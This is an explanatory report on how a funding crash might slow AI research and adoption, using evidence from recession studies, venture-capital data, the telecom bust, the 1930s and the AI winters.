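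Redesign is the hardest cause to classify. It costs money because it takes staff away from their usual work, but doubling the budget does not halve the time it takes. People have to try a new arrangement, see what goes wrong and try again.

The effect of a crash depends on whether these delays overlap. Suppose a firm needs one year to buy and connect an AI system and four years to redesign its work, and a shortage of money doubles the first period to two years. If the firm can do both at once, it still finishes after four years, so the crash causes no delay. If the redesign can't begin until the system works, the firm finishes after six years instead of five. In both cases, the total time grows by a much smaller percentage than spending falls.

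The damage is much greater if the firm gives up halfway. A firm that runs out of cash during the dip may cancel the project, lose the staff who understood it and start again years later. A crash would therefore do the most harm to firms that had begun a major reorganisation and could not yet show results.

A crash would threaten light use of AI much less than heavy use. An office worker who asks a chatbot to check a letter needs almost no equipment, and the owner of a small shop can keep paying $20 a month in a bad year. A crash would therefore probably slow growth in how heavily people use AI more than it slowed AI's spread to new places. This might not hold if developers responded by ending free access, because many people in poorer countries would not or could not pay.

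### How many firms and workers use AI?

Official surveys found that far fewer firms used AI than the number of chatbot users would suggest. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, about 4 per cent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in late 2023, and a little over 9 per cent by the middle of 2025. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, reported that 13.5 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025.

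Measured rates of AI use depend heavily on which firms are surveyed and what they are asked. In 2021 nearly 23 per cent of American manufacturers reported at least one AI-related technology, while two years later the Census Bureau found 4 per cent among all firms. The rates differ because the earlier survey covered a broad list of technologies in one industry, and the later one covered recent use in production across the economy. Growth within a single survey is more reliable than its level, and on that measure use roughly doubled in two years in America and rose by half in one year in Europe.

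Workers adopted AI faster than their employers. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming modelled a survey on the American government's labour force survey and found that, by late 2024, about 23 per cent of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only about 9 per cent used it every working day. These figures predate the AI agents of 2026, and current rates are probably a good deal higher.

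### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best place to see what happens after people adopt AI, because the models are good at it and programmers started using them early. "AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review" (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, doubled per developer, and the firm did not undo a larger share of them.

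Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the results in September in "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?"

A rough calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose each release needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, testing and reviewing. If coding used to take about 36 per cent of the time, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast without changing the other work, releases rise by 30 per cent. Even if AI made coding instant, releases would rise by only 56 per cent. To get more, firms would have to speed up or remove some of the other work.

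An order from managers can change one stage of the work quickly, as it did at the firm that He and colleagues studied. But whether customers get better software depends on the later stages, and on whether they wanted more software. Factory owners who attached an electric motor to an old line of shafts had the same problem, because they had changed only one part of the factory.

### Will AI spread faster than electricity did?

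Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI models, building useful products, and people adopting those products, and they expect adoption to move only as fast as organisations and laws can change. They expect firms to adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

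Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. They also doubt that AI is spreading faster than the personal computer did, because buying a computer was a large expense and trying a chatbot costs almost nothing.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the opposing view, which is common among people who work on AI safety. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and soon afterwards to exceed the best people at nearly every mental task. Some think it could then compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

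Much of the evidence for this view concerns capability. Williams points to the faster doubling of time horizons, AI's proofs of famous mathematical conjectures and the poor record of cautious forecasters. In 2022, a group of forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July of that year. These are good reasons to distrust anyone who expects the frontier to stall. They are weaker evidence about diffusion, because a model's ability to prove theorems doesn't show how quickly hospitals will change the way they work.

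The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI can do the reorganising itself. An electric motor could not design a new factory, but an AI agent may be able to connect a firm's software, rewrite its procedures and train its staff. If so, integration and training could take only weeks, and redesign might take months. People would still have to agree on rules and liability, unless they handed those decisions to AI too.

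Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's researchers reorganised much of their work around AI within about a year, so a firm can move very quickly if its staff know the technology and its managers depend on it. But software releases rose by only 30 per cent, even though the field has few legal barriers and unusually willing users. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, concedes that none of their arguments is decisive and thinks the arguments can show at most that the change will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect.

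AI could also spread through new firms with no old habits to change. Unit drive did best in new plants, which owners built when money was easy to raise. New firms designed around AI would also need investors, and would be among the first to lose them in a crash. Established firms could then take longer to reorganise, because they would face fewer fast competitors.

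## Do firms cut research or adoption in a recession?

Firms usually cut both research and adoption of new technology in a recession, but which falls further has varied. American firms cut research unusually hard after the 2001 recession, while slower adoption caused most of the damage to productivity after 2008. Young firms that depend on investors are the most likely to cut research, which suggests that AI developers might do so in a funding crash. AI's customers mostly pay for it out of their own sales, so they would slow adoption mainly if those sales fell.

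### Why research ought to rise in a slump

A firm loses less by moving people from production to research when its products are selling badly. Suppose an engineer earns a firm $1,000 a day on production in a boom and $600 in a slump, while a day of the engineer's research leads to ideas worth $800 in either period. The firm should then do its research in the slump. Economists associate this argument with Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that downturns helped long-run growth.

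American firms generally cut research in recessions, according to Barlevy's *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007). Barlevy's *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?* (2005) uses data from 1954 to 2002 to show that either spending on research and development (R&D) or the number of industrial scientists and engineers fell in almost every recession year; the early 1980s were the exception. A given amount of research seems to produce about as many patents in a recession as at other times, so researchers had not run out of ideas.

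Scarce credit doesn't seem to fully explain why R&D growth slows in recessions. Barlevy looked at listed firms that had at least $50 million in cash or a net worth of $150 million, roughly the richest third, which should have had the money to keep up their research. Their R&D growth dipped even more in recessions than that of firms in general, and it also fell in the early 1980s, when total R&D was still growing.

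Barlevy's own explanation is that rivals learn from a new idea and soon compete away its profits, so the inventor cares most about sales in the next year or two. In the example, an idea might be worth $1,100 if found in a boom and only $500 if found in a slump, so the firm would do its research in the boom after all.

AI developers fit this description fairly well, because rivals often match a new model within months. Barlevy's argument implies that even a rich developer would spend less on the next model if customers stopped buying. But a developer that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals, so each has a reason to keep going.

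### Firms that can borrow and firms that can't

Credit plays a larger role in French data. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012) followed 13,000 firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms that could borrow freely did more R&D in bad times, as the theory predicts, while firms short of credit did less.

The pattern appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets. A lender can seize a building if a borrower defaults, but can't easily seize a half-finished research project. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the firms that cut research, since they mostly rent their chips and need outside money.

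R&D at credit-constrained French firms fell sharply in recessions and did not rise by as much in recoveries. A lab that behaved this way would never catch up to its pre-crash path, even after funding returned.

Barlevy's American study suggests that a company with plenty of cash, like Google, would still trim research when sales fell, while the French study by Aghion and colleagues suggests that it would hold research steady or increase it. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. In lecture slides on the French study, Aghion and colleagues state the theory as a prediction about the share of investment that goes to long-run projects, while Barlevy tracks the growth of R&D spending. If a firm cuts machinery spending by 30 per cent and research spending by 10 per cent, research takes up a larger share of its investment even though the firm spends less on it.

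A firm's wealth also affects its choice. Ottonello and Winberry (2024), in *Capital, Ideas, and the Costs of Financial Frictions*, found that firms with low net worth concentrate on buying equipment and buildings, and turn to innovation as they grow richer. A crash that wiped out much of a developer's wealth might push it back towards whatever earns money soonest. However, this evidence is about firms building up wealth, and firms that suddenly lose it may behave differently.

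### How much a recession slows adoption

The best evidence on adoption comes from Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019). *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* tracks how 26 technologies, including CT scanners, tunnel kilns, computer typesetting and tufted carpets, spread among firms between 1947 and 2003. The data cover 21 technologies in Britain and five in the United States.

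Let m be the share of potential users that have adopted a technology. Anzoategui and colleagues take the ratio of adopters to non-adopters, r = m / (1 − m), and define the speed of diffusion as the yearly change in its logarithm:

speed = ln(r this year) − ln(r last year)

If use follows the usual S-shaped curve, this speed stays constant even though the share rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In practice, the speed tends to fall as a technology gets older. After allowing for age, the estimated drop in speed is about 0.037 for each 1 per cent that output per person falls below its trend, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.017 to 0.058.

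The share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5 per cent in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025, a speed of 0.47. The table applies the estimate to AI use in 2026, assuming that the speed would otherwise have stayed the same.

| Output per person | Speed of diffusion | Share of firms using AI a year later |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 0.47 | 28.6% |
| 1 per cent below trend | 0.43 | 27.8% |
| 3 per cent below trend | 0.36 | 26.4% |

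A recession that left output 3 per cent below trend would therefore reduce the number of new adopters that year by about a quarter. The confidence interval for the last row is 25.2 to 27.6 per cent.

The estimate may be too low for digital technology. Anzoategui and colleagues also studied the spread of broadband, online buying and online selling in Britain. In the recession of 2008–2009, these technologies spread about 75 per cent more slowly on average, and their speed of diffusion later settled about 10 per cent below its average. A 75 per cent slowdown would leave 22 per cent of EU firms using AI after a year.

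Output and a technology's age together explained only about an eighth of the year-to-year variation in how fast each technology spread, so most of that variation had little to do with recessions.

### Research or adoption after 2008?

American productivity grew unusually slowly after the financial crisis of 2008. Between 2005 and 2015, output for a given amount of labour and capital fell by about 8 percentage points relative to its trend. Some economists blamed bad luck, because the slowdown had begun around 2004, before the crisis. Anzoategui and colleagues built an economy-wide model to separate the effects of bad luck from those of firms cutting research and adoption.

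In the model, research adds to a stock of technologies, Z. Firms must then spend money and skilled labour to turn each technology into something they can use, and the stock they have adopted is A. Adopted technologies change from one quarter to the next by this rule:

A next quarter = φ × [A + λ × (Z − A)]

φ is the share of technologies that do not become obsolete, Z − A is the stock of technologies that nobody has adopted yet, and λ is the share of that stock that firms adopt each quarter. Anzoategui and colleagues set the normal value of λ at 5 per cent, so firms take 20 quarters, or five years, on average to adopt a new technology. If λ fell to 4 per cent, the average would rise to more than six years.

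No statistics cover adoption spending across the economy, so they inferred λ from other data, including output, wages, interest rates and R&D. They concluded that research and adoption together accounted for about 6 of the 8 points of lost productivity. The main cause from 2005 to 2007 was a decline in the productivity of research, and once the recession began it was slower adoption of technologies by firms.

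Research held up comparatively well after 2008. R&D spending fell less sharply relative to the economy than it had after 2001, and the stock of unadopted technologies reached its highest level in data going back to the 1980s. Consistent with this, other research that Anzoategui and colleagues cite found that the productivity gap between each industry's leading firms and the rest widened during the recession.

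The conclusion about 2005 to 2007 is less secure. The model calculates how much research firms would have wanted to do and attributes any large shortfall to a fall in research productivity. A shortage of money that affected only technology companies would produce the same shortfall. Around 2001, soon after investors had abandoned internet companies, R&D fell in 19 of the 29 industries examined, and by about 20 per cent in computers and in software. But patents per researcher also fell after 2001, which supports the productivity explanation.

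The evidence on adoption is stronger because it does not come only from the model. The fees that American firms paid to use universities' inventions fell with the economy and had not recovered by 2014. Adoption in the model also responds only about half as strongly to the economy as it did in the records of the 26 technologies, so the model probably does not overstate the role of adoption.

The period after 2008 suggests that a general recession would hold back AI's customers more than its largest developers. But the damage after 2008 depended on the Federal Reserve, which could not cut interest rates further to revive demand because they had already fallen to about zero. After the deep recession of 1981–1982, by contrast, the government and the Federal Reserve acted forcefully, output recovered quickly, and productivity suffered no lasting harm. In the autumn of 2026 the Federal Reserve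 was still raising rates, so it would have plenty of room to cut them if inflation allowed.

### Start-ups that live on investors' money

Barlevy reports that companies with at least 5,000 employees carried out 81 per cent of privately funded American R&D between 1957 and 1998. Young firms can still cause large swings in total R&D, because their budgets rise and fall with the funding available to them.

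Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing innovation and growth*, studied American high-tech firms during the research boom of the 1990s. These firms fund R&D from cash flow and share sales, both of which are volatile. Cash flow and share sales had significant effects on R&D at young firms but not at mature ones. The effects were large enough for changes in the supply of finance to explain most of the boom. The steep fall in R&D after 2001 is consistent with the same effects working in reverse.

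OpenAI and Anthropic are young firms that sell shares to pay for research, so on this evidence their budgets would be far more exposed to a funding crash than Google's.

Venture capital funds buy stakes in start-ups, and records of their deals show which young firms lose funding first. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) matched such records to 2.68 million American patents issued between 1976 and 2017. Patents from venture-backed firms were 2.9 times as likely as the average patent to be among the 1 per cent most cited by later patents. The next table shows what changed in recessions for early-stage firms and for late-stage firms, which are established start-ups that may already cover their costs.

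| What Howell and colleagues measured | Early-stage firms | Late-stage firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of venture deals | 30% lower | no clear change |
| Money invested | 39% lower | lower, but possibly by chance |
| Extra chance that a patent is among the most cited 1 per cent | falls from 2 points to 1 | no decline |

The quality of patents from venture-backed start-ups fell in recessions because investors chose different firms. Howell and colleagues found no decline when they compared the same firm's patents in booms and recessions. Venture funds backed less adventurous start-ups and saved cash for companies they had already invested in. The share of deals led by an existing investor rose by 3.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

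Firms that had raised money in the six months before a recession showed no clear drop in patent quality, apparently because they could wait out the worst of the recession. Anthropic, which sold shares in November 2026, would be in a similar position if a deeper crash followed soon.

Weak demand does not seem to have been the main reason for the cuts. In the months after Covid-19 reached the United States in March 2020, early-stage deals fell from 114 a week to 75. Across 139 industries, Howell and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between the fall in deals and the fall in share prices. Investors cut back in nearly every industry, including those that were doing well. Losses in one industry can also lead investors to cut back in another. Howell and colleagues cite Townsend (2015), who found that venture funds with heavy losses on internet companies became more likely to abandon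 biotechnology firms.

*Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, a later version of the paper, traces the pattern to early-stage investments in start-up hubs. Investors there back more daring firms in booms, and those firms are more likely to run out of money in a downturn. Many AI start-ups are in such hubs.

This record offers limited reassurance about OpenAI, even though it is a late-stage company, because the deals in the data were far smaller than the $20 billion it was seeking in December 2026, and few investors can write cheques of that size. The evidence applies better to the thousands of small firms that build AI products for hospitals, law firms and shops. If investors made 30 per cent fewer early-stage deals, fewer of these products would exist, which would slow the spread of AI even if every customer still had money to spend.

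Research staff might also leave their employers. Bai (2025) found in *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* that start-up jobs created when venture money is plentiful end sooner, and that people in them are more likely to leave venture-backed firms altogether within two years. Scientists and engineers hired in such booms also gained seniority more slowly over the following two to five years. In a crash, some researchers who joined AI start-ups in 2025 and 2026 would probably move to the large developers, and others would leave the field.

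### When a recession speeds adoption up

Some adoption appears to speed up in recessions. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn studied the skills that American employers asked for in job advertisements. Skill requirements rose more in the metropolitan areas that the 2008 recession hit hardest, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. Areas and firms where requirements rose also tended to invest more in equipment.

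The effect was strongest in routine office jobs, such as bookkeeping. Hershbein and Kahn concluded that employers were replacing routine work with machines and software, and hiring more skilled people to work alongside them. In an earlier version, Hershbein and Kahn (2016) found that existing firms raised their requirements and that newer firms with higher requirements replaced older ones.

Employers might become choosier when many people are out of work. That would explain a rise during the recession, but it is harder to explain that way why the difference lasted so long and came with investment in equipment. Wages in the affected office jobs also rose relative to others, which a surplus of applicants would not cause.

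This seems to contradict Anzoategui and colleagues, who found that technologies spread more slowly in recessions. But Hershbein and Kahn compared hard-hit places with others, so their method can't show whether adoption rose or fell nationally. The studies also cover different technologies. Many of the 26 that Anzoategui and colleagues studied were costly industrial equipment, such as furnaces and kilns, that a firm buys to produce more or better goods. Hershbein and Kahn studied changes that let a firm manage with fewer routine workers, which become more attractive when it has to cut costs.

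Barlevy's argument about copying helps explain the difference. A firm that installs software already on sale gives its rivals no new idea to copy, so it has no reason to wait for a boom. Barlevy cites Francois and Lloyd-Ellis (2003), who reviewed studies showing that retooling, retraining and reorganisation tend to happen in recessions.

A general recession could therefore push some firms to use AI more heavily, especially for the paperwork that clerks and junior staff do. These would mostly be firms with enough cash to get through early losses like those American manufacturers suffered when they adopted AI. The change would also be abrupt, and the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* quotes Hershbein and Kahn's warning that when change comes in bursts, many workers' skills lose value at the same time.

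### A crash in one industry is different

Most of these studies describe recessions that affected the whole economy. If a funding crash stayed within AI, some of the causes the studies identify would be missing. The table compares the two situations.

| Possible cause | General recession | Crash confined to AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's customers sell less | Yes | Hardly |
| AI's customers struggle to borrow | Often | Only if lenders' losses spread |
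| Customers have idle staff to retrain | Yes | No |
| Customers are under pressure to cut staff | Yes | No |
| AI developers struggle to raise money | Usually | Yes, and probably more than in a general recession |

In a crash confined to AI, most of the reasons for customers to slow down would therefore be absent, and so would the pressure that made some of them automate in 2008. If the crash lowered output per person by 1 per cent, perhaps because data centre construction stopped and shareholders spent less, the earlier estimate implies only about 9 per cent fewer new adopters among EU firms the following year.

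Research at frontier AI developers would be less protected than the historical record suggests. Ordinary R&D spending goes largely to people, and a firm that keeps its scientists through a bad year keeps most of its research going. Frontier developers spend heavily on chips, which they can give up much faster where the contracts are short.

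## What happened to research and use after earlier technology crashes?

After earlier technology crashes, use of the technology usually kept growing, while research shrank if the struggling industry had been paying for it. Research continued where it was cheap or where someone outside that industry paid. The telecom bust of 2000 to 2003, the American Depression of the 1930s and the two slumps known as AI winters each show part of this pattern. Frontier AI research would be harder to protect because it requires large capital investment.

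### The telecom and dot-com bust

Before the dot-com crash, more money went into telecom networks than into websites. Failed sites such as pets.com are the best-remembered part of the crash, but they had needed little physical investment. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the telecom boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They trace both to changes in technology and regulation, which made the market's future very hard to forecast.

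The most expensive mistake was overestimating the growth of internet traffic. Companies laid fibre-optic cable in the belief that traffic was growing tenfold a year, when it was only doubling. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko calculated that the length of fibre installed in American long-distance networks grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Better equipment also let each fibre carry about 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Demand, which included telephone calls as well as internet traffic, grew about fourfold. Even if demand had doubled every year from then on, it would have taken seven years to match that growth in capacity.

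The Nasdaq index fell 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and took 15 years to regain its peak. *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that more than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by 2002. One of them, Global Crossing, had built a network linking more than 200 cities. It owed $12.5 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, Knowledge at Wharton reported, and two Asian companies offered $750 million, or 6 per cent of that debt, for a controlling stake.

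Annual capital spending by American broadband providers fell by 52 per cent in three years, from $118.1 billion in 2000 to $57.0 billion in 2003, almost back to its 1996 level, according to the trade association USTelecom (2018). The highest figure since the bust was $102.4 billion in 2022 (USTelecom, *2023 Broadband Capex Report*, 2024). Spending in 2024 was $89.6 billion (USTelecom, *2024 Broadband Capex Report*, 2025), still below the peak of 24 years earlier, even before adjusting for inflation. But the peak included a great deal of fibre that nobody needed, and spending had returned to the level of 1998, a more ordinary year, by 2013.

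### Research after the telecom bust

Research at the equipment makers shrank quickly. Lucent Technologies had inherited most of Bell Labs, the AT&T laboratory where scientists invented the transistor. According to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*, it was the world's largest maker of telecom equipment in 1999, with revenue of $38.3 billion and 153,000 staff. By 2006 its revenue had fallen to $8.8 billion and its staff to 29,800, although it had also spun off several divisions.

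Bell Labs had about 600 researchers in the autumn of 2001, half as many as in 1999, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001). The number doing basic research in the physical sciences had dropped from about 110 to about 60. Some of the scientists who left had moved to Agere, a component maker that Lucent was spinning off, but Agere then laid off about a third of its workforce.

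Lucent gave Bell Labs roughly 1 per cent of its revenue, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). At that rate, Bell Labs would have received about $380 million in 1999 and about $90 million in 2006. AT&T, which had kept a smaller laboratory of its own, cut its research budget from nearly $140 million in 2001 to less than $60 million in 2004. Start-ups could not make up for these cuts, because venture investment in telecom companies fell from a peak of nearly $5 billion in the second quarter of 2000 to about $560 million a quarter within two years, and was still at that level in 2006.

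Nortel, then Canada's largest technology company, tried harder to protect its research. *Nortel doomed by tech blind spots, buying binge and failure to listen* (Henderson, 2015) lists its yearly research and development spending, apparently in Canadian dollars. This spending fell by 53 per cent between 2000 and 2003, from $5.9 billion to $2.8 billion, but rose from 13 to 20 per cent of revenue. These figures imply that revenue fell even more, by about 70 per cent. In US dollars, Nortel's *Form 10-K* for 2003 shows a drop in research and development spending from $3.1 billion to $2.0 billion in the last two of those years.

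A University of Ottawa team that Henderson describes found that Nortel shifted its remaining research money from open-ended work towards products it already sold. It released no significant new products between 2002 and 2009, when it went bankrupt, though its engineers still led the world in some wireless and optical technology. The team blamed managers, who had bought dozens of companies and neglected Nortel's own laboratories, so a lack of money was not the company's only problem.

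The crash worsened a decline in long-term research that was already under way across the telecoms industry. People at the former Bell laboratories told the National Research Council that 80 to 90 per cent of the work there was now aimed at short-term results. The council dates the start of this shift to the government's break-up of AT&T in the 1980s, which exposed the company to competition. Industry researchers' share of the papers in one leading communications journal fell from about 70 per cent in 1970 to about 7 per cent in 2003.

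Some research continued at low cost. In Physics Today's *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant* (2007), a Bell Labs physicist recalled that colleagues could still buy helium and make new materials while Lucent, the lab's parent company, was losing money. Other researchers moved to universities, which offered steadier funding.

### Why people kept going online

Internet use grew throughout the bust. The table shows USTelecom's spending figures alongside Pew Research Center surveys from each spring and estimates of traffic on America's main internet links each December. The traffic estimates up to 2002 come from Odlyzko, and a later one from his university is from an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Internet traffic*. A terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes.

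| Year | Broadband providers' capital spending | Adults with home broadband | Traffic, in terabytes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $118.1 billion | 1% | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | $111.5 billion | 6% | 40,000–70,000 |
| 2002 | $72.0 billion | 11% | 80,000–140,000 |
| 2003 | $57.0 billion | 16% | no estimate |
| 2004 | $57.5 billion | 24% | no estimate |
| 2006 | $70.1 billion | 42% | 450,000–800,000 |

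Home broadband spread at a speed of 0.55 from the spring of 2001 to the spring of 2003 and 0.45 over the next three years, by the measure of diffusion speed that Anzoategui and colleagues use. The recession and the loss of half the industry's capital spending did not clearly slow broadband's spread.

Internet traffic grew more slowly after 2002, about 1.5-fold a year instead of doubling, using the midpoint of each range. But according to Wikipedia's figures, growth stayed at about 1.4-fold a year until 2011, long after funding had returned, so the slowdown probably had more to do with the internet's age than with the crash.

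Use could grow while spending fell because companies had already built the long-distance part of the network. Odlyzko estimated that carrying all traffic on the main American long-distance links, known as the backbone, would cost about $2 billion a year, out of a market for internet connections worth about $15 billion. The backbone cost about $3 a month per home user. Most of the cost of a connection was in the last stretch to the customer, where providers could often upgrade existing telephone and television lines.

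Firms also bought unused fibre, known as dark fibre, at low prices. Google was doing so by 2005, according to a news report shared on a mailing list for network engineers (Sobol, *Not OT*, 2005). Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* (2006) reported that the glut was shrinking as more of the fibre came into service. The network company Level 3 had just bought the fibre of a rival, ICG.

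Universities also benefited. The share of American academic institutions that used dark fibre to reach their internet provider rose from 29 per cent in 2005 to 47 per cent in 2011, according to Communications of the ACM. Companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of that decade, and installation in 2011 was the highest since 2000.

### The United States in the 1930s

The Depression was far deeper than the telecom bust. American shares lost almost 90 per cent of their value between 1929 and 1932, and the Dow Jones index did not regain its old peak until 1954. Real output fell by 26 per cent, and about a third of banks suspended business. Private investment fell by roughly nine-tenths by 1932 and did not pass its 1929 dollar value until 1941.

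Despite the Depression, the economic historian Alexander Field called the 1930s "The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century" in a 2003 paper. He found that total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by about 2.3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941 in the private economy outside farming. It grew by 2.0 per cent a year in the 1920s and 1.9 per cent from 1948 to 1973.

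Field also points to direct signs of research. American manufacturers employed about 6,300 research staff in 1927, 10,900 in 1933 and 27,800 in 1940. The chemical company DuPont invented nylon and Teflon in those years. Governments paid for part of the progress by building roads that let trucking companies move goods more cheaply.

The economic historians Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer dispute Field's ranking in "The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy" (2019). They covered more industries, measured workers' skills more carefully, and concluded that productivity growth in the 1930s was not the fastest of the century. Productivity also rises when firms apply older inventions, such as the electric motors of the 1920s, so Field's figures reflect both research and use. The count of research staff is better evidence than these figures that large companies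 kept their laboratories going.

Independent inventors fared worse. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) uses a century of American patents to compare areas the crisis hit hard with areas it hit less. Patenting by independent inventors fell sharply in the harder-hit areas and stayed low, mostly because they lost access to finance. Young and inexperienced inventors suffered most.

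Large firms in the same areas became more innovative, and the increase was strongest among young and inexperienced inventors, who found it hardest to carry on alone. *Crisis Innovation*, an earlier version of the study by Babina and colleagues, found that inventors moved into firms, where they produced patents with greater impact. Later patents cited work from harder-hit areas as often as before, so the lost ideas seem to have been mostly minor.

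If AI followed this pattern, researchers at small companies would join Google or another rich developer, and the best work would continue there. But Babina and colleagues compared places, so they could not tell whether the whole country invented more or less than it would have without the Depression. A researcher in 1935 also needed little more than a salary, a bench and materials, which a large firm could supply from its ordinary income.

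Households' use of new technology depended on the kind of cost. The table gives approximate shares of American households, based on the census and official historical statistics.

| Technology | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 40% | 83% |
| Electric service | 68% | 79% |
| Mechanical refrigerator | 8% | 44% |
| Telephone | 41% | 37% |

The telephone was the exception. The share of households with one fell to about 31 per cent by 1933 and was still below its 1930 level a decade later. A telephone required a monthly payment, whereas a family that had bought a radio could listen for little more than the cost of electricity. Like a telephone, a paid AI subscription is a recurring expense that people could cancel in a hard year, though many would still have a free chatbot.

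### The first AI winter

Early AI research depended on a few government agencies, so a handful of officials could end a line of work. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field. The Lighthill report, published in 1973, argued that programs that worked on small puzzles would fail on real problems because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. He most harshly criticized attempts to build general-purpose robots. The council then cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities. At Edinburgh, work on an advanced robot called Freddy ended.

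In 1969, the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to funding research with a direct military purpose. The department's research agency, ARPA, had funded much of American AI and became less patient with open-ended projects. It spent about $15 million on a five-year programme to build systems that could understand speech. By 1976, one of them, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, could recognise about 1,000 words and met most of the programme's goals. ARPA did not fund a follow-up.

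These sums were small, and other research also continued on small budgets. At Stanford University, researchers with medical funding built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred hand-written rules to advise doctors on infections. Researchers in Marseille and Edinburgh developed the programming language Prolog. Both projects contributed to the next boom, in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules.

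Use of AI could hardly fall, because almost nobody outside laboratories used it in 1973. It rose from about 1980, when the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using an expert system to check customers' orders. Public funding returned soon afterwards. Japan started its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, and Britain and the American defence agency answered with large programmes in 1983. Funding in Britain therefore took about ten years to recover.

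### The second AI winter

The next slump began in 1987. Many companies ran expert systems on Lisp machines, expensive computers built for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. By then ordinary workstations could run the same programs almost as well for much less money, and the Lisp machine market, worth about half a billion dollars a year, collapsed. Symbolics, the leading maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Expert systems also disappointed many buyers, because staff had to keep updating the rules and the programs failed on cases the rules did not cover. The defence agency cut its AI budget too, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

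Research on Lisp hardware stopped almost completely, and work on large expert systems shrank, but existing systems often stayed in use. Companies moved the systems' rules onto ordinary computers and stopped calling the result AI, so the crash hurt the firms that sold the technology more than the people who used it.

Research on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, continued with little money. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten postcodes, and by the late 1990s a successor was reading several million American cheques a day. Telephone customers in effect paid for that research. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network with a longer memory, which Google and others later used for speech and translation. The telecoms crash reached this research in 2002, when LeCun left AT&T as its laboratory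 shrank.

Computer chips improved throughout the second AI winter because people bought personal computers for reasons unrelated to AI. Intel's leading processor had 275,000 transistors in 1985 and 3.1 million in 1993. Later, people who played video games paid for the development of graphics chips, which also suit neural networks because graphics and neural networks both need many simple calculations at once.

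In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained an image-recognition network in less than a week on two graphics cards made for gamers. The network easily won the field's main competition. Google bought the researchers' small company the next year, and investors came back to AI.

No consistent record of AI investment covers these decades, so the length of the slump depends on which event marks its end. If the 2012 result marks the end, the second winter lasted 25 years. That is probably an overestimate, because by then firms such as Google were already spending heavily on machine learning under other names.

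### How the cost of frontier research has changed

In each earlier case, frontier research cost little compared with rolling out the technology, or a funder outside the slump paid for it. The table compares these arrangements with those of AI developers in 2026.

| Case | What frontier research mostly needed | Who kept paying in the slump |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | Scientists and laboratories | Equipment makers, on much smaller budgets, and universities |
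| 1930s | Scientists and engineers | Large firms with their own income |
| AI winters | Researchers and ordinary computers | Universities, public agencies and telephone customers |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Chips, power and data centres | Customers, investors and lenders, if they stay willing |

AT&T's research budget in 2001 was nearly $140 million, about one eight-hundredth of what American broadband providers spent on their networks that year. The companies that came out of the old Bell System together spent $6 billion on research and development, mostly development, or about 5 per cent of that network spending.

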